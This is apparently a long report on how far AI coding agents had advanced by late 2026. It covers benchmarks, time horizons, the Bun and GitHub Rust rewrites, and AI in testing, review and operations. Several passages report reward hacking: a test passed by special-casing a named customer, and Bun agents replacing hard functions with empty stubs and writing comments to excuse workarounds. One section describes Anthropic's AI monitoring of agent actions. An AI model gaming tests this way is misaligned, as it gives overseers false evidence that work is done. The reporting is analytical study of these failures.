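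At the deadline in March 2026, AI was not writing essentially all of the code at Anthropic, let alone in the world, though it was for some individuals. One Anthropic employee said in about May that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, so they had stopped well before the deadline.

A kinder verdict appeared on the technology blog Daring Fireball, whose author had saved the forecast for a year, expecting it to look ridiculous. In *Claim Chowder* (13 March 2026), he wrote that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. He thought Amodei's main mistake was implying that AI would write the code people had been writing, when much of the new code was for programs nobody would have written before. He suggested that people might be writing roughly as many lines as a year earlier, with AI writing ten times as many on top.

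In that case AI's share would be ten elevenths, or 91%, even though people would write as much code as before. The author offered this as a guess and cited no count. But it is a plausible way for the share to reach 90%, and it would satisfy the forecast as worded, which did not require people to write less code.

### What a miss costs a forecaster

A standard way to grade a forecast is the *logarithmic score*, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in *bits*. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

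Amodei gave no probability, so the example uses the 65% that Greenblatt inferred for the forecast coming true within six months. Suppose a sceptic gave it 30%. It failed, so what matters is the probability that each of them left for failure:

- Amodei: log₂(0.35) = −1.51
- the sceptic: log₂(0.70) = −0.51
- the difference: log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.35) = log₂(2) = 1 bit

A lead of one bit means that the sceptic gave the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by two to one. That penalty is modest, and a single success could cancel it, since Amodei would have gained log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.30), or about 1.1 bits, if the forecast had come true.

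The more confident a forecast is, the larger the penalty if it misses. If Amodei had given 95%, the sceptic would have gained 3.8 bits. If his "may" meant 30% and the sceptic gave 5%, Amodei lost only 0.4 bits when the forecast failed in March 2026.

Greenblatt had predicted that the forecast would fail, and guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. In the simple yes-or-no example, he would have won that much by giving the forecast about a 20–25% chance of coming true. If he had been certain it would fail, he would still have won only 1.5 bits. The comparison is approximate because he was imagining a full set of probabilities for different dates. He also worked out both sides' probabilities after he knew the result, when it is easy to overestimate how doubtful one had been.

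A yes-or-no score doesn't measure how late an event is, which matters here because the threshold was passed within two years. By Anthropic's published counts, Claude's share of the code went from more than 80% in the fourteenth month to more than 90% in the eighteenth. Amodei had forecast three to six months, so on the reading most favourable to him, he was about 8 to 12 months late. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the change took 16 months instead of four and a half, or about three and a half times as long as he expected.

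People who expected much slower change could easily have been further off than Amodei. A forecast in March 2025 that Anthropic would pass 90% in 2028 would have missed by more months than his did. If the error is measured as a ratio, which penalises long forecasts less, only a forecast of 2030 or later would have done worse. Greenblatt's guess of 9 to 15 months was closer than either, but he made it seven months later, when by his own estimate the company was already halfway. The comparison is still open for the world's code, and each month that AI's share stays below 90% favours the slower forecasters.

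## How well does AI carry out a programming task that someone has specified?

The share of a company's code that AI writes does not measure the quality of that code. Evidence from 2026 suggests that coding agents complete most clearly specified tasks that would take a skilled programmer a few hours. They have also finished a few jobs that would have taken a team a year or more, where a computer could check nearly every step. They are still better at passing automatic checks than at producing code that a project's maintainers would accept without changes.

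### How an agent fixes a bug

In *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Kasper (2026) explains that a coding agent's harness assembles the information the model needs and runs a loop. Each time the harness opens a file or runs a command, it adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model makes no further requests or when the loop reaches a limit on time or cost.

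Suppose a developer gives an agent the complaint from "Smith, Jones Ltd", whose exported columns slip one place to the right.

1. *Read.* The agent searches the code for the export button, opens the file behind it, and finds that the program joins the values in each row with commas.
2. *Plan.* It decides to put quotation marks around every value, so that a spreadsheet will treat a comma inside them as ordinary text.
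3. *Edit.* It changes the line and adds a test for the new behaviour.
4. *Run the tests.* The new test passes, but an old one now fails, for a customer called Bob "Ace" Smith. The quotation marks in his name end the value too early.
5. *Revise.* The agent reads the error, looks up the rule that marks inside a value have to appear twice, corrects the line and runs everything again.

The test that it added in the third step might look like this:

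`assert export_row(["Smith, Jones Ltd", "120.00"]) == '"Smith, Jones Ltd","120.00"'`

The old program returned `Smith, Jones Ltd,120.00`, which a spreadsheet splits into three columns. Because of the last step, a mistake in the first attempt does little harm if the agent detects it and can try again.

How well AI carries out a specified programming task depends partly on the harness, meaning the tools and interface the model works through. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites the SWE-agent project's finding that the same model did materially better or worse with different harnesses. A score on a coding test therefore measures the model and harness together.

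### Training and checking with tests

Model developers can use the same kind of test for training. In one common method, the model attempts a task eight times and a computer runs the tests on each attempt. If two attempts pass, they each score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely, in proportion to how far they beat the average (0.75), and makes the choices in the failing ones slightly less likely (−0.25). Nobody has to read the programs. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the attempts don't change the model, so developers need many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

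Some tasks have a better measure than pass or fail. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

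An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. It could pass the comma test by adding a special case for the one customer named in the test, and training on test results alone would reward that as much as a proper fix. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It occurred in 13.8% of attempts at SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks that Bhati describes.

Tests that an agent writes for itself are an even weaker check. In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which Bhati also cites, agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved, and many of these tests only printed values for the agent to read. Telling the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the results.

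### SWE-bench and the tests that followed it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known public measure of coding agents. It consists of 2,294 problems that developers had already solved in twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the original bug report and the project's code as it was just before the fix. It must write a change without seeing the tests that the developers added with their fix. The change counts as a solution if those tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

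According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of the problems in SWE-bench to *saturating* the benchmark, or scoring close to 100%, in two years. Most scores published in recent years are for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that programmers checked for fairness at OpenAI's request.

The checking missed some faulty problems. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that one leading model did not solve consistently and, as Bhati reports, found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A test might require a particular function name that is not in the bug report. A model that failed every faulty problem could score at most 84%. Scores well above that suggest either that many of the faulty problems could still be solved or that models had been trained on the solutions, since the problems and fixes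 are public. The audit found a risk that models had been trained on them. The rise from a few per cent to 80% therefore reflects a real gain in ability, but the last part of that rise is hard to interpret.

Several harder tests have taken over. SWE-bench Pro keeps SWE-bench's format but requires larger code changes, and takes some of its problems from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete on the command line. GitHub uses Terminal-Bench's second version to compare harnesses, and found that the same agent's results vary from run to run, so a lead of a point or two may be due to chance. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 real freelance jobs for which clients had paid about a million dollars in total.

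SWE-Marathon tests how well agents handle long tasks. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and in the first study no agent solved more than 30% of the tasks on the first try. Models have improved quickly since then, so that figure is better read as an early result than as a limit.

### The time horizon

A percentage score on a fixed set of problems stops being useful once models solve nearly all of them. METR, the evaluation group behind the screen recordings and the study of experienced developers, uses a measure with no built-in maximum, called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

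METR first pays people with relevant skills to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and times them. The tasks run from a few seconds' work to many hours. Models then attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, whatever *b* is. With a horizon of 12 hours and, for easy arithmetic, a *b* of 1, the model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours is the time a person would need. The model may finish such a task in minutes, though people sometimes take the horizon to mean that it works for 12 hours.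 A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over 12 hours' work, because half of those attempts fail.

According to estimates Anthropic gives for its own models, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in a year, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the task length now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. For Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

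To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few that take a person more than a day. If the four-month doubling had continued from March 2026, the projected horizon for December would be about 57 hours, more than a working week. Models stronger than Mythos Preview have since come out.

The tasks are also tidier than much paid work, with a clear goal and no colleagues to consult, because a computer has to be able to score most of them. The people METR timed were usually new to each task. An engineer who has worked on a program for years may fix in one hour what takes a newcomer five, so for her a 12-hour horizon would mean about two and a half hours of work.

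### Code that passes and code that maintainers would merge

METR has also checked whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. In a study reported in August 2025, it gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, missing documentation, and working code that was untidy or hard to follow.

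In a larger comparison in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR concluded that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this estimate because the maintainers also rejected some human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, and some of the rejected changes would probably have been accepted after one round of revision.

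The newest agents in that comparison dated from late 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' then and roughly as good by May 2026, though not all agreed. If they are right, the gap has narrowed a lot. But these are impressions of their own company's product, and Anthropic's engineers direct the agent as it works, whereas METR's maintainers saw only a finished change.

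Evidence from ordinary use suggests that a large gap remained between what users asked for and what agents produced. In SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, users committed 44% of the code that agents wrote, according to Bhati. Users corrected the agent, interrupted it or otherwise objected in 44% of turns. Not all the discarded code was bad, since people also change their minds about what they want. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but nobody has shown that they have closed it.

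### Success in real sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic also has evidence from its own engineers' daily work with Claude Code, which benchmarks don't cover. It sorts the sessions by difficulty into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. The open-ended problems, which are the hardest, have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

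In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

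The percentage comes from a Claude model that judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. An engineer who stops complaining may be satisfied, but she may also have given up and fixed the code herself, or not found the fault until a week later, and the judge cannot always distinguish these cases. Because it is a Claude model, it may also miss the kinds of mistakes that Claude tends to make. Engineers also change what they ask for as the models improve, so the May and November sessions contained different mixes of tasks. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings.

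The earlier figure limits how lenient the judge can have been. Six months before, it passed only about 26% of open-ended sessions, so it cannot have been passing more than about 26% of failures. Suppose the worst, that every session it passed back then was really a failure. If it went on passing 26% of failures in May and recognised every true success, the true rate in May was about 68%:

*0.68 × 100% + 0.32 × 26% = 76%*

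By this reasoning the true rate was somewhere above two thirds, but the reasoning rests on a weak assumption, that the judge's errors stayed the same. A better model's failures are likely to look more convincing, so a judge that caught most of the clumsy failures in November could miss more of the plausible ones in May. Asking engineers some weeks later whether the work from a sample of sessions had held up would settle the question better than having any judge read transcripts.

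### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The largest jobs that agents completed in 2026 were rewrites of existing programs. Bun, a tool for running programs written in JavaScript and the related language TypeScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs Sumner, so *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes his employer's product.

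In Zig, the programmer must free each piece of memory exactly once. Bun's developers kept finding places where they had forgotten to do this, or where the program used memory after freeing it, which can crash the program. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after it is freed. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought rewriting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, working on nothing else. In May 2026 he tried rewriting Bun in Rust with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

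He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents then worked out which part of the code should be responsible for the memory of each piece of data in the program. After a trial on three files, he had the agents translate all 1,448.

The agents worked in teams of four. One translated a file, two reviewed the changes, and the fourth applied the reviewers' corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner writes that none of the code worked at first.

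Some of the trouble came from agents interfering with each other's work. Within two minutes of the start, one had set aside unsaved changes in their shared folder and another had wiped them. Sumner banned the commands that had caused the damage. Agents also cooperate badly in controlled tests. Bhati reports that in CooperBench, agents were about 30% less successful when two of them split a pair of tasks than when one did both.

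The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. When asked to make everything compile, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty ones that would compile, an example of reward hacking in a real project. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours. He dealt with most problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than the code.

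The agents then worked through Bun's tests, which make over a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged just over a million new lines. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

### What happened to Bun after the merge

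After the merge, Anthropic put the new version of Bun into Claude Code on 17 June, but other users had to wait for a release. Willison (2026), a programmer, looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release and that the number of open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in under three weeks. He added that the $165,000 did not seem to include the servers that ran the tests. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of promised release dates, starting with 7 July, that passed without a release.

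Bun (2026) announced the stable version on 20 August, 109 days after the rewrite began. The part that made headlines took 11 of those days. The other 98 were not all repair work, because the release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues.

By July the developers had found and fixed 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, programmers often write checks that something is true at a certain point. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust leaves one kind of check, including the code inside it, out of the finished program. One check in Bun also added a file to a list. The finished Rust version never added the file, and in some projects this broke a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them.

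Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, asked why Bun's tests had not caught the old bugs if they were thorough enough to validate a million lines that nobody had reviewed. *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 on the dispute, quotes his question. Sumner did read much of the code alongside the original, though he could not have read all of it. Kelley was otherwise right to question the tests, which apparently missed the 19 faults too.

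But the Rust compiler also catches many memory mistakes that appear too rarely for a test to trigger, and the reviewing agents compared the new code with the old. On balance, the results support Sumner. The new version fixed 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the old one. When it packaged the same project 2,000 times in a row, its memory use levelled off at 609 MB, while the old version's climbed to 6,745 MB.

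### GitHub's rewrite, one piece at a time

GitHub took a more cautious route when it used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, the harness that connects sessions, tools and model calls, from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026), who did the rewrite, reports that it produced 800,000 lines of Rust in live use. The work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 worth of tokens.

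Sumner replaced everything at once because he expected a gradual rewrite to need a lot of temporary code. Toub replaced the old program in pieces, through 128 pull requests. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) reports that the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against each new piece. For one part, 15 agents worked at once, each on its own copy of the code, which avoids the collisions Sumner had. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub kept shipping releases throughout.

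GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues of Toub, the engineer, reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. No person read all 800,000 lines of code. GitHub measured the new version as three to six times faster in its standard set-up. Toub estimates that before agents, the job would have taken a whole team a year or two.

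For decades the standard advice was never to rewrite a program from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a well-known essay from 2000 in which Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. It lists Shopify, X and Discord among the other companies that have recently taken on rewrites. As late as 2025, Gu and colleagues thought that moving a large program to another language would often need substantial human oversight, and gave the example of an upgrade to a new version of one language that took a year. They were right about the oversight, since Sumner spent most of his 11 days watching the agents, but the time needed has fallen much further than their examples suggested.

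### Why an old program is such a good specification

A year's work for three engineers is far beyond any time horizon that METR has measured. The agents managed it because the job could be divided into short pieces. Three engineers work roughly 690 days in a year, or about half a day for each of the 1,448 files. Another of Anthropic's examples could be divided in the same way. Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 and cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, which is about a day per fix. Agents that can reliably do half a day's work, and can check each piece, can complete years of such work by running in parallel.

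The old program supplies the checks, because anyone unsure what the new one should do can run the old one and see. If the invoice company moved its program to Rust, nobody would have to decide again whether cancelled invoices belong in the export, because the agent would copy what the old code does. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the existing code the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. A running program has some behaviour in every case, including those a design document leaves out and those its programmers never thought about.

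Bun also had the advantage that its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version. If they had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in translating a test can hide the same mistake in the program.

A new program has none of this. Before an agent can test a new export button, somebody has to decide what a correct export is. Some projects fall in between because their new code has to match an existing program. In February 2026, one engineer spent about a week and $1,100 on vinext, a reimplementation of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. The project's own account listed four conditions for its success, including a well-specified target, and said the approach would work much less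 well if any one of them were missing.

Agents can also build large new programs. A team at OpenAI, initially three engineers, used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines that hundreds of colleagues came to use. This took five months, while a similar number of lines took 11 days at Bun. The comparison is loose because the teams used different models and worked differently, but the difference is what one would expect if developers spend much of their time on a new product working out what it should do.

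Copying an old program also copies its faults. In one of the 19 problems in the new Bun, an agent had put in a temporary limit on the number of file names the program could store, and nobody replaced it. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and large projects reached it. This exposed a second mistake, an off-by-one error in the size of a list, which the agents had translated faithfully from the original Zig code.

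## How much of the work before and after coding has AI taken over?

AI now writes and runs many of the tests for new code, does a first review of proposed changes, and traces faults in running systems to their causes. People still make most decisions about what to build and when to release it. There is less evidence about the stages further from coding, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and use them more heavily than most companies do.

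The evidence is uneven partly because of how researchers test AI. As Bhati points out, a coding benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when the code passes hidden tests. Work at a company starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and continues through security review, deployment, monitoring and maintenance. Bun's rewrite was unusually close to benchmark conditions because the old program already defined what the new one should do.

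### Requirements and the choice of what to build

Anthropic says its staff make more of the decisions about their work as they gain experience. A new employee might be told, "The export button isn't working, please fix it." A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method herself. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out the method for a loosely described problem, but its judgement about which goals to choose is still far worse than people's.

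Agents already draft and check requirements documents for some developers, but it is hard to say how much of the requirements work they have taken over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) measures this indirectly. It uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the text that OpenAI researchers' coding agents produced by type of AI research work. The amount of text grew for every type between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

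That share would be small whoever made the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out. "Drop the export button and fix the search page first" is one sentence, while the code for either takes thousands of words. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence, though it describes what the company does, not what the agents could do.

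Testing requirements work properly would be slow and expensive. Researchers could check whether an agent asks about cancelled invoices when someone playing the customer forgets to mention them. But finding out whether an export button was worth building takes months of real use, and researchers still wouldn't know how the rejected ideas would have done.

### Design

Agents now do much of the design work for individual problems. In the open-ended Claude Code sessions at Anthropic, Claude usually had to find an approach as well as carry it out, and the company counted most of these sessions as successful.

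Anthropic's most detailed example is about designing experiments. In April 2026 it reported giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would close half of the gap.

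Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for the two people, though the computing cost only about $18,000. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents immediate feedback on each design.

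Software architecture rarely has such a score. Building the invoice file in the background may look like a good design until two other teams need to change that part of the program. In 2025 Microsoft Research observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 real problems from software projects. According to Bhati, they solved about half, and those who worked with the agent step by step did better than those who handed over the whole problem at once. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of how much steering they need now.

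### Writing tests

Agents write tests routinely, and the better evidence concerns whether those tests are any use.

Bhati describes TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta that generates tests and then filters them. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably, and 25% increased *coverage*, the share of the program's code that its tests run. In other trials across Meta, the tool improved 11.5% of the classes (units of code) it was applied to, and engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. The filters were as important as the model because they discarded most of its tests before engineers had to read them. The tool dates from 2024, and today's models would probably produce fewer tests that don't compile.

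Coverage is a weak guide to quality, though. This test runs the faulty line in the export code:

`assert export_row(["Smith, Jones Ltd", "120.00"]) is not None`

It checks only that the program returned something, so it passes even when the comma has pushed every column to the right.

Requiring tests to pass causes another problem. If the comma fault is already in the program, a test with the correct answer fails, and the filter discards it. A tool like this is therefore good at protecting what a program already does but poor at finding existing faults. To find those, somebody has to know the right answer independently of the code, which means going back to the requirements. Chen and colleagues' finding that many agent-written tests merely print values suggests that agents, too, often use tests to see what a program does instead of checking what it should do.

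### Code review

Code reviewers look for mistakes and check whether a change fits the rest of the program and whether colleagues will understand it. At Google, according to Bhati, developers spend an average of about 60 minutes on each change dealing with review, between sending the change out and submitting it. Google has automated parts of this work with one system that proposes edits to address reviewers' comments and another, AutoCommenter, that checks tens of thousands of developers' code against the company's recommended practices.

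Anthropic goes further and has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. To test it, the company went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, because all those bugs had got past the people and tests in place at the time. It is much weaker evidence for replacing people. Suppose a year's changes contain 1,000 serious bugs, of which people and tests stop 970 and the other 30 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 30 would leave 20. But the test doesn't show how many of the other 970 it would have caught. If it also caught a third of those, relying on it alone would let through about 667 bugs.

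The test also used past changes that were already known to be harmful, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug, but engineers would soon have ignored it.

Another difficulty is that the same model may write and review the code. Two reviewers who each miss one bug in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they share the same blind spots. Bhati therefore recommends combining different kinds of evidence, and more of it for risky changes. GitHub, for example, checks agents' changes for known types of security flaw, unsafe outside libraries and passwords left in the code. It says similar checks on its own agent have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025. Such checks are useful partly because they don't depend on the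 judgement of the model that wrote the code.

People still approve changes at most companies, and at Anthropic their reviews have become a bottleneck. Besides finding bugs, reviewers contribute in ways that are much harder to count, such as noticing that a change solves the wrong problem.

### Release

Much of the mechanical work of releasing software was automated before language models. Ordinary scripts can package a program, install it on a few servers, check for errors and restore the old version if errors rise. The main remaining step is deciding whether to go ahead, and companies seem reluctant to give that decision to AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. An agent that can do all that could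 easily run the deployment command too, but Claude stopped because a person was responsible for the outcome.

There is some evidence about how releases go when companies use more AI, but little about releases that AI manages. Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. Bhati reports that higher AI use was associated with faster but less stable delivery, which roughly means that more changes caused problems and needed repair. The survey can't show that AI was the cause, since companies in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and break more things. The fall in rollbacks that Pichai reported at Google in October 2026 suggests that releases there became more stable, but it covers only one company and four weeks.

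### Operation and incident repair

Once a program is running, somebody has to notice when it fails, find the cause, limit the damage and repair it. Anthropic's case of the crashing training jobs is an impressive example of finding the cause, which took Claude about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. But an engineer had already noticed the crashes, and Claude could experiment on the running jobs, which would be riskier on a payment system that customers were using. It is also a single case that Anthropic chose to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often agents find the cause of an incident or make one worse.

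OpenAI's evidence is less dramatic but covers more people. Its researchers say agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams held regular office hours for such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels for technical help, and they don't seem to have moved to another channel run by people. The simplest explanation is that researchers now ask an agent first, though they may have become more reluctant to ask for help, or the systems may have become more reliable.

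Agents also create a new kind of operations work, because somebody has to monitor them. At Anthropic, AI does most of the monitoring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. The other reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person, so the value of human review depends on how well the AI chooses them.

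Handing daily operation to AI can make rare failures harder for people to deal with. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand, adding, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Naur worried that understanding of a program would be lost when the people who built it left, but here it is being lost while they are still there.

A good benchmark of incident repair would include false leads, missing records and fixes that do further damage, and would also score whether the agent noticed the fault. Most of the evidence here is company anecdotes, which can't substitute for such a benchmark.

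### Long-term maintenance

Maintenance includes fixing old bugs, replacing outside libraries, closing security holes and keeping a program easy to change. Agents are strong at the parts that divide into separate repairs, as Claude showed with its 800 fixes in April 2026. They are also very good at finding problems that need fixing. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security effort, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Progress was then limited by how quickly the vulnerabilities could be fixed, since each program's maintainers have to check a repair, release it and get users to install it.

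SWE-bench doesn't measure whether agents can maintain one program for years, because every problem starts from code that human developers wrote and maintained. An agent therefore never has to deal with problems caused by its own earlier shortcuts. A better test would give agents a small program and fifty successive requests, and measure whether the fiftieth took longer or broke more than the first. It could also compare agents with human teams given the same requests.

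Some long-term evidence can't exist yet, because Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and no program it built from scratch is even two years old. Popescu and colleagues found that open-source projects later changed agents' code more than people's, which may be an early sign of trouble. But people also change code because it is in active use, and the agents in that study date from summer 2025.

### When the coding is the hard part

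So far the stages close to the code look the most automated. OpenAI's figures complicate that picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up its own AI research. The results, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them, count tasks that researchers gave to agents and that the agents finished without human intervention:

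| Tasks given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison. If the updated method also leaves out uncertain tasks, the comparison covers mainly work with a recognisable right answer, and is weaker evidence about tasks such as choosing between two reasonable designs.

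OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. Such a change could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose agents finish 60% of the easier two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of the harder ones. If 26% of the tasks in March were easy, the overall rate is 23%. If 72% were easy in October, it is 46%, although the agents are no better:

*0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%*

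*0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%*

That is unlikely to be the main explanation. The models improved over those seven months, and OpenAI found earlier in the year that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Such tasks would tend to lower the success rate, so the true improvement could be larger than the table shows.

The October figures still look low compared with METR's time horizons, which had reached 12 hours for the best models by March. The gap may be partly because METR mostly timed newcomers on tidy tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers know the company's systems well.

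Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for *inference and serving*, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

In the software lifecycle, monitoring counts as operation and writing serving code counts as coding, so agents did much better outside coding than in one difficult part of it. Serving code has to handle many requests at once on expensive chips, where a small mistake can slow everything down or mix up users' data. It has high logical complexity in Gu and colleagues' sense and must fit into a large system that other people are changing. By contrast, Claude's 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's small training program came in a self-contained task with fixed checks. A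 task's difficulty seems to depend more on such features than on whether it counts as coding.

The 79% also needs caution, because if most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reported "no problem" would usually be right. The share of real faults that agents caught would be a better measure of monitoring. The two kinds of task may also have differed in length.

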